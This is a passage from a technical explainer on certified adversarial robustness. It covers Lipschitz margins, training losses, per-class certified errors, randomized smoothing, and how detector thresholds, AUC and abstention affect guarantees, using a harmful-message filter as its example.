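The simplest such score is s(x) = x. With the threshold at 37.5, the filter correctly classifies 10 harmless messages and 11 harmful ones, so its error is 19 in 40, or 47.5%. A score that falls by 1 between pairs gets 22 right, for an error of 45%, which is lower than the 47.5% that Béthune and colleagues give as the minimum for any score with the maximum mean gap. In general, with n messages per class, the error is at least ½ − 1/n, which still approaches one half as n grows.

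A different 1-Lipschitz score makes no errors. It crosses the threshold halfway between every pair of neighbouring messages, and its absolute value equals the distance to the nearest crossing. The two outermost messages have a margin of 1.5, and all the others have a margin of 0.5.

| Score | L | Mean margin | Clean error | Certified error at ε = 0.4 | Certified error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
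| Straight line | 1 | 1.5 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Rising and falling | 1 | 0.55 | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The straight line has almost three times the mean margin, but most of it comes from a few messages far from the threshold. A harmful message at 79 has a margin of 41.5, which outweighs many small errors in the mean but prevents only one error. An evaluator who reports a mean certified radius could therefore prefer the filter that gets nearly half its decisions wrong.

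At ε = 0.5 the order reverses, and the straight line is the best possible score. If we pair each harmful message with the harmless one that follows it, the two messages are exactly 2ε = 1 apart in 19 of the 20 pairs. By the pairing argument, every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 47.5% at this budget. Both scores have L = 1, but which one is more robust depends on the budget.

### How training distributes the margins

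The example shows that even with L fixed, training determines which inputs get the available margin. For a given budget, increasing an input's margin helps only if it lifts the margin from below Δ to at least Δ. Cross-entropy does not reflect this threshold, so designers of Lipschitz networks have changed the loss.

The hinge loss, max(0, Δ − M), penalizes an input in proportion to how far its margin M falls short of Δ, and is zero for inputs that reach Δ. The HKR loss, −M + α·max(0, m − M), also rewards a larger mean margin, where m is the target margin and α is the weight on the shortfall. With α = 0, minimizing the HKR loss gives the score with the largest mean gap, and as α grows, the loss approaches the hinge loss. For the 40 messages and m = 0.5, the straight line has a lower HKR loss than the rising and falling score only when α is below about 0.1.

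A smooth alternative subtracts an offset m from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature T, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by T. Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced the version without a temperature, and Brau and colleagues credit Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert with adding it. With two classes, the loss is

T·log(1 + e^(−(M − m)/T)).

As T approaches 0, this becomes the hinge loss with target m. For large T it is close to a constant minus M/2, so training maximizes the mean margin. The usual offset is m = Δ. An input whose margin is 0.5 above the offset has less than 1% of the influence of one 0.5 below it at T = 0.1, and about 61% at T = 1. Raising T therefore favours margins large enough to withstand large budgets and puts relatively less weight on inputs near the threshold. Brau and colleagues report the same pattern in practice, with higher temperatures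 improving certified accuracy at large radii but reducing clean accuracy.

Dividing a trained network's scores by a temperature does not change its decisions or certificates, as shown earlier. But temperature does matter during training under a fixed L, because the network cannot compensate by making its scores steeper. Béthune and colleagues point out that changing the temperature in cross-entropy is equivalent to changing L, so training a 1-Lipschitz network at T = 1/32 is the same as training a network with L = 32 at the default temperature. Chiron and colleagues' LiST networks best matched confidence to accuracy at roughly L = 32.

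The default T = 1 can thus make 1-Lipschitz networks look less capable than they are. With a well-chosen temperature or hinge margin, Béthune and colleagues trained a small 1-Lipschitz network that reached 88.2% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images. Lower temperatures required more training images to close the gap between training and test accuracy.

Another method, GloRo, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. If the true class scores 2.0, the runner-up scores 1.5 and √2·L·ε is 0.7, the extra class has the highest score, 2.2, so the input has no certificate at this budget. Ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes then rewards predictions that are both correct and certified.

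EMMA refines this by making the offset depend on which rival class is closest to the current input. Training then enforces a large radius against that rival instead of requiring the same lead over every class. This avoids imposing large margins against unlikely errors, such as mistaking a cat for a truck.

BRONet (2025) uses a loss called logit annealing, which weakens the reward for an input once its margin is well above the target. Brau and colleagues explain that this keeps the network from using its capacity on inputs that already have certificates. They describe all of these losses as ways to allocate a fixed margin budget. This description fits the distance limit well, although a real network may not use the whole budget.

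### Different certified errors at the same L

A network's certified accuracy at several perturbation sizes shows how well it uses its margin budget. We can use the accuracies that the LipNeXt paper lists for earlier networks to work out how many test images fall into each range of certified radius. Rescaling a network does not change the radius, so we can compare the networks as if they all had L = 1.

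| Network | Test images | Wrong | Radius up to 36/255 | 36/255 to 72/255 | 72/255 to 108/255 | Above 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | CIFAR-10 | 28.4% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | Tiny-ImageNet | 58.8% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
| LiResNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 59.1% | 14.7% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 8.9% |

For AOL Large, the three middle ranges have the same width and contain almost the same share of images. Its near-threshold share therefore grows nearly in proportion to the budget, as a power law with α = 1 predicts. Almost half of the images lie beyond all three ranges. Prach and Lampert added the temperature to the loss in the work that introduced AOL, and a high temperature should produce a network like this one, with many large margins and modest clean accuracy.

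BRONet has 2.5 percentage points fewer images than LiResNet in the lowest range of radii and 3.2 points more in the highest. The logit annealing loss may contribute to this, but the two networks also have different layers, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the loss.

More training data can also increase the margins while L stays the same. Brau and colleagues report that images from generative models have raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks by up to 8%. They also cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set increased certified accuracy by about 5%. They expect this approach to have limits, since each further gain of the same size requires doubling the training set again.

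## When one class has smaller margins than another

A Lipschitz constant gives every class the same sensitivity bound Δ, but each class has its own near-threshold share. Suppose 99% of the messages a filter receives are harmless and 1% are harmful. The margins in each class are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and Δ = 0.5, as in the earlier example, but the mean margin is 3 for harmless messages and 0.6 for harmful ones.

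| Messages | Share of inputs | Clean error | Near-threshold share | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99% | 0.13% | 0.5% | 0.62% |
| Harmful | 1% | 27.4% | 18.6% | 46.0% |
| All | 100% | 0.41% | 0.67% | 1.1% |

Almost half of the harmful messages are misclassified or have no certificate, but an operator who sees only the bottom row would conclude that the filter almost always works. A filter that flags nothing has a certified error of exactly 1%, slightly lower than this filter's 1.1%.

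A class's certified error is at most the pooled certified error divided by the class's prior. This limit is about 1.1% for harmless messages but above 100% for harmful ones, so the pooled error guarantees nothing about harmful messages. The pooled error can also fall without any benefit to the rare class. Raising the mean margin of harmless messages from 3 to 3.5 cuts the pooled certified error from 1.1% to 0.59% but leaves the certified error on harmful messages at 46%.

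The pooled certified error depends on the class mix, even if the filter stays the same. The error is 0.67% if one message in 1,000 is harmful, 5.2% if one in ten is, and 23% if half are. A balanced test set would give a certified error about 20 times higher than the filter's certified error in use. The error within each class does not depend on the mix, as long as the messages in that class stay similar.

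Attackers also influence the mix of classes. Someone trying to get harmful content past the filter sends only harmful messages, so the relevant limit is 46%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, make the same point about self-driving cars, which can be unsafe despite a good average if the vulnerable class is "human".

### Averaging margins by class: the GF-Score

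Benz and colleagues found large accuracy gaps between classes even in networks trained on balanced image collections, and adversarial training usually widened them. The pattern hardly depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between any two architectures' per-class deviations from average accuracy was above 0.93. They suspect that a network does badly on a class when another class looks like it, as with cats and dogs. This fits the distance limit derived earlier, by which two nearby inputs with different labels can't both have large margins.

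Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, propose a way to audit such gaps without running attacks. They build on a single robustness figure for a whole classifier, which Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, had introduced. Each image x with true class y receives the score

g(x) = √(π/2) · max(p_y(x) − max_{j≠y} p_j(x), 0),

where p_k is the output for class k after a sigmoid or softmax. This is the margin between two outputs, with negative values replaced by 0, multiplied by about 1.25. The GREAT Score is the mean of g over all images, and Shah and colleagues take the mean within each class. Weighted by class size, the class means add up exactly to the overall score, as group means always do.

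They applied this to 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist attacks. Of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, 13 had their lowest score on "cat" and the other four on "dog". "Automobile" had the highest score in ten of the 17. The other five models classify ImageNet photographs, and two of them had a class with a score of 0.000, meaning they got essentially every image of that class wrong or only barely right.

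Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores have a larger gap between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness. In their table of CIFAR-10 results, the rank correlation between the overall score and this gap is about 0.90. But a gap tends to grow when all the scores grow. The Gini coefficient in the same table, which measures inequality relative to the mean, has a rank correlation of about −0.81 with the overall score. The model with the highest overall score, 0.526, has the lowest Gini coefficient, and its score of 0.335 for "cat" is higher than the overall scores of nine other models. I therefore find the evidence for a tension weak.

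These class scores are average margins, which do not determine the certified error. As in the earlier example of 40 messages on a line, a few large margins can raise the average even when many margins are small. Because these margins are at most 1, Markov's inequality limits the share of examples with a margin of at most Δ to (1 − mean)/(1 − Δ). For "cat" in the highest-scoring model, the mean margin is about 0.27, so this limit is at least 73% for any Δ.

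The scores can also differ widely between models that withstand attacks about equally well. Two of the CIFAR-10 models keep 73.7% and 72.9% accuracy under RobustBench's standard attack, but their overall scores are 0.105 and 0.488.

g(x) is not a certified lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the decision at x, although both papers describe it as one. As the temperature approaches 0, the decision boundary stays where it is, but g(x) approaches 1.25 for every correctly classified image, even one only 0.01 from the boundary. The error is in the proof by Li and colleagues, which starts from a valid certificate, the margin divided by a local Lipschitz constant, but then replaces the constant with a smoothing result. That result limits how much an average over generated images changes when the generator's random input shifts, and it doesn't cover perturbations of the images themselves.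 The class scores are still a quick way to find classes on which a model is less confident, but turning them into certified errors would require a valid Δ and the full margin distribution of each class.

### Class imbalance and the tails of the data

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain theoretically how training for robustness can itself widen the accuracy gap between a common and a rare class. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, they study two classes whose inputs are normally distributed with different means but the same covariance matrix. One class is R times as common as the other. They compare the linear classifier with the lowest clean error to the one with the lowest robust error, and measure the accuracy disparity of each, which is the majority class's clean accuracy minus the minority's.

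The effect appears even with one input dimension. Suppose the filter's score is the input itself, so L = 1 and an attacker can shift the score by the full Δ = 0.5. The class means are 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 apart, and R = 99. The threshold that minimizes clean error is log(R)/3.6 ≈ 1.28 from the midpoint between the means, on the harmful side. Harmful messages then have a mean margin of 1.8 − 1.28 = 0.52.

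An attacker can move each class 0.5 towards the other, which reduces the gap between them to 2.6. The threshold with the lowest robust error is then log(R)/2.6 ≈ 1.77 from the midpoint, and the mean margin of harmful messages falls to 0.03. The clean error on harmful messages rises from 30% to 49%, while the clean error on harmless messages falls from 0.10% to 0.02%. The attack makes the score weaker evidence about the label, so the best threshold depends more on which class is common.

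With more than one dimension, robustness can also change the direction in which the classifier measures the inputs. Hu and colleagues prove that the two clean errors have the form

minority error = Φ(−a + log(R)/s), majority error = Φ(−a − log(R)/s).

*a* is half the distance between the class means along the classifier's direction, in standard deviations, and *s* is the separation that remains after the attack. For the classifier with the lowest clean error, *s* is the full separation. Requiring robustness never increases *a* or *s*. A smaller *a* raises both errors, but a smaller *s* raises the minority's error and lowers the majority's. Hu and colleagues prove that the disparity increases for every R above 1. The increase grows with R as long as the minority's error stays below one half.

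In the paper's example, each input has 52 independent features with variance 1. In the minority class, four features have a mean of 1 and 48 have a mean of 0.5. The majority class has the same means with the opposite sign. R is about 7.4, and an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.75. The robust classifier ignores the 48 weaker features because the attacker can reverse the sign of their means. The clean errors below are from the paper, and the robust errors follow from the same set-up.

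| Classifier | Minority clean error | Majority clean error | Minority robust error | Majority robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest clean error | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 93% | 84% |
| Lowest robust error | 50% | below 0.1% | 93% | 0.6% |

Only the majority class gains robustness, and almost all the lost accuracy is in the minority class. With balanced classes, the robust classifier would have a clean error of 2.3% on each, so the imbalance causes most of the minority class's 50% error.

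These results depend on the thin tails of the normal distribution. Hu and colleagues also consider Cauchy distributions, in which extreme values are much more common. Let d be the largest difference between the class means in any one feature. If R is at least 2 + 4d² (18 when d = 2), both optimal classifiers assign every input to the majority class, so robustness cannot make the disparity worse. If the means are far enough apart for the given R, robustness reduces the disparity.

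For one-dimensional normal distributions, the threshold's distance from the midpoint is log(R) divided by the gap between the means, so the distance grows as an attack narrows the gap. For well-separated Cauchy distributions, the distance is about half the gap times (√R − 1)/(√R + 1), so it shrinks as the gap narrows, and the minority class benefits.

In experiments, adversarial training increased the disparity whenever the classes were imbalanced. The increase grew with R for normally distributed data and for MNIST digits. For CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, it fell almost to zero at R = 5 and R = 10, because the ordinary classifier already misclassified nearly all of the minority class. Hu and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 behaves more like heavy-tailed data. They found that its images are more scattered than MNIST's, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish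 it.

### Smoothing shrinks compact classes

Randomized smoothing can create a gap between the classes' margins without any imbalance. Suppose an ordinary classifier assigns class A to every input between −1 and 1 on a line, and class B to the rest. The input 0 lies a distance of 1 from the nearest boundary. In the units used earlier, where Δ = ε, smoothing with noise level σ gives this input a margin of 0.84 at σ = 0.5 and 0.48 at σ = 1. Above σ = 1.48, more than half of the noisy copies of any input land outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier never predicts A. If class A instead covered everything above −1, the margin at 0 would be exactly 1 at every noise level.

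Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that this happens in any number of dimensions. A decision region of finite size shrinks once σ is large enough and eventually vanishes. An unbounded region that fits inside a sufficiently narrow cone also shrinks, but it need not vanish. The effect is stronger in high dimensions because Gaussian noise moves an input by about σ√d in d dimensions. In a two-class problem, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ ≈ 0.65 if d = 3 and at σ ≈ 0.14 if d = 50. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by about 28, while the certified radii are usually below 2.

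Mohapatra and colleagues then measured the accuracy of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers on each class. They had trained the networks on noisy images, as is usual before smoothing.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on the weakest class | Accuracy on the strongest class | Mean certified radius of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |
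| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 |

The last column makes more noise look better because it leaves out the images the classifier now gets wrong, many of which belong to the weakest classes.

Training on noisy images is only a partial remedy. Without it, a classifier with σ = 0.5 had 0% accuracy on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one. At σ = 1, training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the weakest class's accuracy from 22% to 28%, but training on 50 copies lowered it to 3%.

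The accuracies above are clean accuracies, whereas Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) report certified accuracies for the weakest class in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. They tested 50 images from each CIFAR-10 class. At σ = 0.5, they compared networks trained on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, with networks trained on noisy images that were also adversarially attacked, following Salman and colleagues.

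| Certified radius | Noisy images: all classes | Noisy images: weakest class | Attacked images: all classes | Attacked images: weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 36% | 59.6% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 26% | 54.0% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 14% | 45.4% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% | 31.0% | 2% |

At a radius of 1.0, training on attacked images raised the overall certified accuracy by 7.6 points, but the weakest class still had a certificate for only one image in 50. At σ = 0.12 and a radius of 0.12, however, the same training raised the weakest class's certified accuracy more than the overall figure, from 38% to 46% compared with 71.4% to 75.4%.

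### Remedies and what they cost the other classes

The simplest remedy is to move the threshold, which enlarges one class's margins at the other's expense. For the filter at the start of this section, some possible choices are:

| Mean margin, harmless | Mean margin, harmful | Certified error, harmless | Certified error, harmful | Certified error, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.57 | 0.03 | 0.11% | 68.0% | 0.79% |
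| 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.62% | 46.0% | 1.1% |
| 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.9% | 24.2% | 3.1% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

The first row has the lowest possible pooled error, so tuning the threshold on that figure would make the filter worse for harmful messages. Equalizing the two errors cuts the rare class's certified error from 46% to 9.7% but raises the common class's error almost sixteenfold. Among a million messages, this would mean about 3,600 fewer certified errors on harmful messages and about 90,000 more on harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

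With more than two classes, the equivalent is to add a constant offset to one class's logit. This increases the margin of every image of that class by the full offset. The margin of an image from another class falls by at most the offset, and doesn't change if another incorrect class still has a higher logit. Raising the "cat" logit would therefore mostly reduce the margins of images that the network nearly mistakes for cats, including many images of dogs.

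A third option is to give one class's mistakes more weight during training. If the score is fixed and only the threshold can change, this just moves the threshold. Weighting harmful messages 99 times as heavily as harmless ones gives the last row of the table, and a weight of about 4.4 gives the second row. But when a network is trained with these weights, it can also learn a different score, so the weak class may gain more than the others lose.

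Jin and colleagues weight particular kinds of mistake using a confusion matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the smoothed classifier labels as i, and its diagonal is zero, so each column adds up to the error of one class. The largest column sum is at most √K times the matrix's largest singular value (which the paper calls an eigenvalue), where K is the number of classes. In simulations with random matrices, the factor was close to 1. Training therefore penalizes each kind of mistake according to how strongly it increases that singular value.

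They fine-tuned existing networks for ten epochs with this penalty and compared the result with four earlier fairness methods. For the network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.5, the weakest class's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 14% to 20%. The earlier methods reached between 16% and 18%. With the penalty, overall certified accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.2%.

The other classes do slightly worse. A rise from 14% to 20% means that at least three more images of the weakest class received certificates. The total over all 500 images fell by one, so the other nine classes together lost at least four certificates. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, although the weakest class also improved in most of the other comparisons.

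Some applications need protection only against certain mistakes. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, assign a cost to each pair of true and predicted classes and compute the certified radius using only the costly predictions. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 gives a skin image a probability of 0.6 for the correct type of cancer, 0.3 for another type and 0.02 for "benign". The ordinary certified radius is 0.19, because the other cancer is the second most probable class. If only "benign" is costly, the radius is 0.58. The classifier may still confuse the two cancers within that distance, but no perturbation smaller than 0.58 can make it predict "benign".

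Xin and colleagues also train networks to enlarge these radii for the chosen classes, and report little loss of overall accuracy. With only two classes, the radius itself cannot improve in this way, because the only possible mistake is also the serious one.

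## Detectors and the choice of threshold

The filter is a detector that looks for one class of input, so it has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of positives (harmful messages) that it fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of negatives (harmless messages) that it flags. The operator trades one rate against the other by choosing the threshold t, and a sensitivity bound Δ on the raw score acts like a shift of that threshold.

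Suppose an attacker perturbs only positives, since people who send harmless messages rarely have a reason to disguise them. A perturbation lowers a positive's score by at most Δ, so the detector can miss that positive only if its original score was at most t + Δ. The miss rate under attack at threshold t is therefore at most the clean miss rate at threshold t + Δ. If someone also perturbs negatives, perhaps to get another person's messages blocked, a negative can set off a false alarm only if its original score was above t − Δ. The false-alarm rate under attack at threshold t is then at most the clean false-alarm rate at threshold t − Δ.

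For example, suppose the scores are normally distributed within each class, with mean 0 for negatives, mean 4 for positives and standard deviation 1 for both, and let Δ = 1.

| Threshold | Clean false alarms | Clean misses | Certified misses | Certified false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 25.1% | 9.2% |
| 1.33 | 9.2% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 37.1% |

At t = 2.33 the clean error rates look good, but an attacker might get a quarter of the positives past the detector. Lowering the threshold by Δ brings the upper bound on the miss rate under attack back to 4.7% but raises the false alarm rate to 9.2%.

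The certified miss rate at t − Δ equals the clean miss rate at t for any distribution of positives, so this result needs no margin assumption. Lowering the threshold from t to t − Δ raises the false alarm rate by the share of negatives that score between the two, which is their near-threshold share at the old threshold. If the negatives' standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the same shift would raise the false alarm rate only to 0.4%. If 30% of the negatives came from one newsletter template that scores 1.5, the shift would add at least 30 percentage points.

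When positives are rare, such a shift adds far more false alarms than it prevents misses, as in the earlier comparison of thresholds. It also makes the detector easier to set off deliberately, as the last column shows. False alarms could stay at 1% and certified misses at 4.7% only if the positives' average score were 5 instead of 4, which would put the two classes Δ further apart.

### Certified confidence

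Some certificates limit how far a confidence score can fall, but the operator still has to choose a threshold. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) averages a network's confidence in a class over many noisy copies of the input. Ordinary randomized smoothing instead counts one vote per copy, so a copy classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%.

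The earlier smoothing formula for votes also holds for average confidence, so an average of e cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − ε/σ). With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, an average of 0.9 can fall as low as 0.78, and an average of 0.6 as low as 0.40.

The average confidence leaves out useful information about how the confidence varies across noisy copies. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network whose confidence is 0.55 on every noisy copy. The formula above guarantees an average above one half only within a radius of 0.063 at σ = 0.5, because it must also hold for a network whose confidence is 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest. They refine the bound by estimating how often the confidence exceeds each of several levels, applying the smoothing formula to each of those probabilities, and adding up the results. In this example, the refined radius would be infinite if the probabilities were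 known exactly, and it is about 0.58 when they are estimated from 100,000 noisy copies with 99.9% statistical confidence.

Neither bound gives a miss rate. Under the simpler bound, with the same σ and ε, a filter that flags messages at an average confidence of 0.7 is guaranteed to catch a harmful message only if its original average is above 0.85. At a threshold of 0.5, the original average must be above 0.69. How many harmful messages meet this requirement depends on the distribution of their scores. Under the refined bound, the largest possible fall in confidence differs between messages with the same original average, so an evaluator has to compute each message's lower limit and count how many of these limits exceed the threshold.

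### What a certified AUC leaves out

Many papers on detectors report the AUC instead of choosing a threshold. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and it equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting half. We can compute a certified AUC by first subtracting Δ from every positive's score. In the example, the clean AUC is 99.8% and the certified AUC is 98.3%. Even with a certified AUC this high, the certified miss rate at 1% false alarms is 25.1%.

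Other detectors with the same certified AUC can be much better or much worse at that false-alarm rate. If, after the subtraction, 1.7% of the positives score below every negative and the rest score above every negative, the detector can catch 98.3% of positives without false alarms. If instead 1.7% of the negatives score above every positive and the rest score below every positive, the threshold has to lie among those top negatives to keep false alarms at 1%, and the detector may miss every positive.

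This is why Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, left out detectors whose developers reported only an AUC: a single AUC gives no useful bound on the robust error. It does give a weak one. Whenever a detector misses a positive and raises a false alarm on a negative at the same threshold, the positive has the lower score, so the pair is in the wrong order. Therefore

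miss rate × false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − AUC.

With a certified AUC of 98.3% and a false alarm rate of 9.2%, the certified upper bound on the miss rate is 18.5% (the true rate is 4.7%). At a false alarm rate of 1%, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules out no miss rate. Adding 10 to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a fixed threshold of 2.33 would then flag almost everything.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) computed a guaranteed AUC for classifiers that should recognise images from outside their task. The score is the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, and it should be low for outside images. An attacker perturbs an outside image to raise this confidence. Interval bound propagation gives an upper limit on the confidence each outside image can reach, and the guaranteed AUC compares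 these limits with the confidence on unperturbed images from the task. The guarantee therefore does not cover attacks that lower the confidence on task images. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) explains why the worst case is computed separately for each outside image. If the single worst image were used for all of them, one confident mistake would push the AUC close to zero.

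For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs from CIFAR-100 as the outside images and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, the results were:

| Training | Clean AUC | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on outside images | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Low certified confidence on 80% of outside images | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
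| Low certified confidence on all outside images | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The true worst-case AUC lies between the last two columns, because an attack may miss the worst perturbation and the intervals may be too wide. For the adversarially trained network, it could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%. The last two rows come from a method that lowers the certified limit on confidence during training. Some of the outside images used in training showed CIFAR-10 objects, and forcing low confidence on all the outside images also lowered confidence on genuine images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore prefer to exempt the hardest 20% of outside images from the worst-case requirement.

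Their results were much better for a classifier of house numbers, which had a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% with CIFAR-10 photographs as the outside images. But if an operator accepts false alarms on 5% of house numbers, the product rule guarantees only that the detector misses no more than 38% of the photographs.

### Abstaining near the threshold

An operator can guard against both errors by having the filter abstain, and send the message to a person, whenever the score of the message it receives is within Δ of t. If the filter flags a message, the score is above t + Δ, so the original message scored above t. If it passes a message, the original scored below t. An attack therefore cannot create a new wrong automatic decision, and the rate of such decisions in each class is at most the clean error rate, again without a margin assumption.

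In the example with t = 2.33, the filter abstains on 9.1% of unperturbed negatives and 24.8% of unperturbed positives. An attacker can increase the second figure by lowering the scores of positives that originally scored up to t + 2Δ so that they fall into the band. As many as 62.9% of positives could then escape automatic flagging, and most of them would go to the reviewers' queue.

Tramèr counts rejecting an unperturbed input as an error. A detector succeeds on an input only if it correctly classifies the original and either rejects or correctly classifies every perturbed version. By this measure a narrower band is better. If the filter abstains within Δ/2 of the threshold, it accepts and correctly classifies any unperturbed input with a margin M above Δ/2. Perturbing that input leaves its margin above −Δ/2, so the filter either abstains or still classifies it correctly. The certified error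 is the share of inputs with M ≤ Δ/2, which is 12.1% for positives and 3.4% for negatives, compared with 25.1% and 9.2% if the filter never abstains.

Allowing rejection has the same effect here as halving the perturbation budget, and Tramèr proves that something similar holds for every detector. A detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, and vice versa. To build the classifier from the detector, one has it search whenever the detector rejects the received input. It looks within ε/2 of that input for a point the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. The search can succeed because the original, unperturbed input is one such point. Any accepted point it finds has the right label because every point searched is within ε of the original. The search is far too slow for a neural network, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that lack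 of data has limited robust classifiers more than lack of computation.

The theorem can be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. Most of these claims came from tests against fixed attacks that did not try to evade the detector. Certified results fit the theorem much better. One certified detector reached 37% robust accuracy at a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel value, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

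### A detector based on the Lipschitz margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, leave the classifier unchanged and reject inputs that could be attacks. Let m(z) be the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up at an input z, which an operator can compute without the true label. If a perturbation within the budget turns an original x into an input x̂ with a different predicted label, then

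m(x) + m(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε = Δ.

This is the earlier limit on the margins of two nearby inputs with different labels, applied to an input and its altered copy. Since m(x) cannot be negative, every successful attack has a lead of at most Δ. A detector that rejects all inputs with a lead of at most Δ therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever method the attacker uses. Its false alarms are the unperturbed inputs whose lead is at most Δ.

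The guarantee is complete when L is known. On SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the detector's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.5% at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compare the detector with a rule that rejects every input whose certified radius is below ε, which gave 59% false alarms on the same network at ε = 0.3. But the certified radius is m(z)/(√2·L), so both rules reject the same inputs if they use the same L and the same constant, and the inequality cannot explain the difference.

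No useful L is available for ordinary pre-trained networks, so the method estimates a local value. The defender attacks the received input z for up to ten steps within the budget, stopping if the label changes, and calls the result z′. Let m′ be the lead of z's label at z′, which is negative if the label has changed. The basic detector sets L′ = (m(z) − m′)/(√2·ε) and rejects z if m(z) + m′ ≤ √2·L′·ε. Substituting for L′ cancels the estimate and reduces the condition to m′ ≤ 0, so the detector rejects an input exactly when the defender's attack reaches the decision boundary.

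This test is reasonable because, if z is a successful attack, the original input lies within ε of z and has a different label. A perfect search would therefore always find a change of label, though a ten-step search may miss it. A second version of the test also climbs from z to a nearby point where the lead is locally highest, the "local centroid", and considers its distance from z.

On 500 ImageNet images with a pre-trained ResNet-50, the results against a standard iterative attack were:

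| ε | Basic: detected | Basic: false alarms | Basic: certified | Centroid: detected | Centroid: false alarms | Centroid: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.0% | 20.4% | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 99.3% | 32.8% | 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 54.8% | 41.9% | 99.8% | 53.5% | 76.3% |

Over ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, both versions detected at least 98.8% of successful attacks, with false alarm rates below 55%. At the largest budget, however, the system rejects more than half of all ordinary images, and its robust accuracy by Tramèr's measure is at most 46.5%. Tramèr's survey lists 54% for an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier at half that distance, so this detector, unlike most in the survey, does not imply a breakthrough in classification.

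The "certified" columns give the share of successful attacks that the detector rejected and for which L′ was large enough for the proof to apply. Checking this requires the original image, which an operator doesn't have, so the share describes the test attacks and can't show which rejections are guaranteed in use. It also depends heavily on the attack. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues maximized the wrong label's lead to evade the detector, the certified share at ε = 0.1 fell to 2.8% for the basic version and 11.6% for the centroid version, and detection fell to 87.4% and 99.0%. A more cautious estimate of L′ raised the certified shares to about 90%, but it caused a few more false alarms and took longer to run.

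The false-alarm rate depends mainly on how close unperturbed images are to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.5, the centroid version rejected 93.6% of unperturbed images. When the network was adversarially trained, which tends to enlarge margins, the centroid version rejected 32.2% and still detected at least 99% of attacks.

### Larger sets of labels

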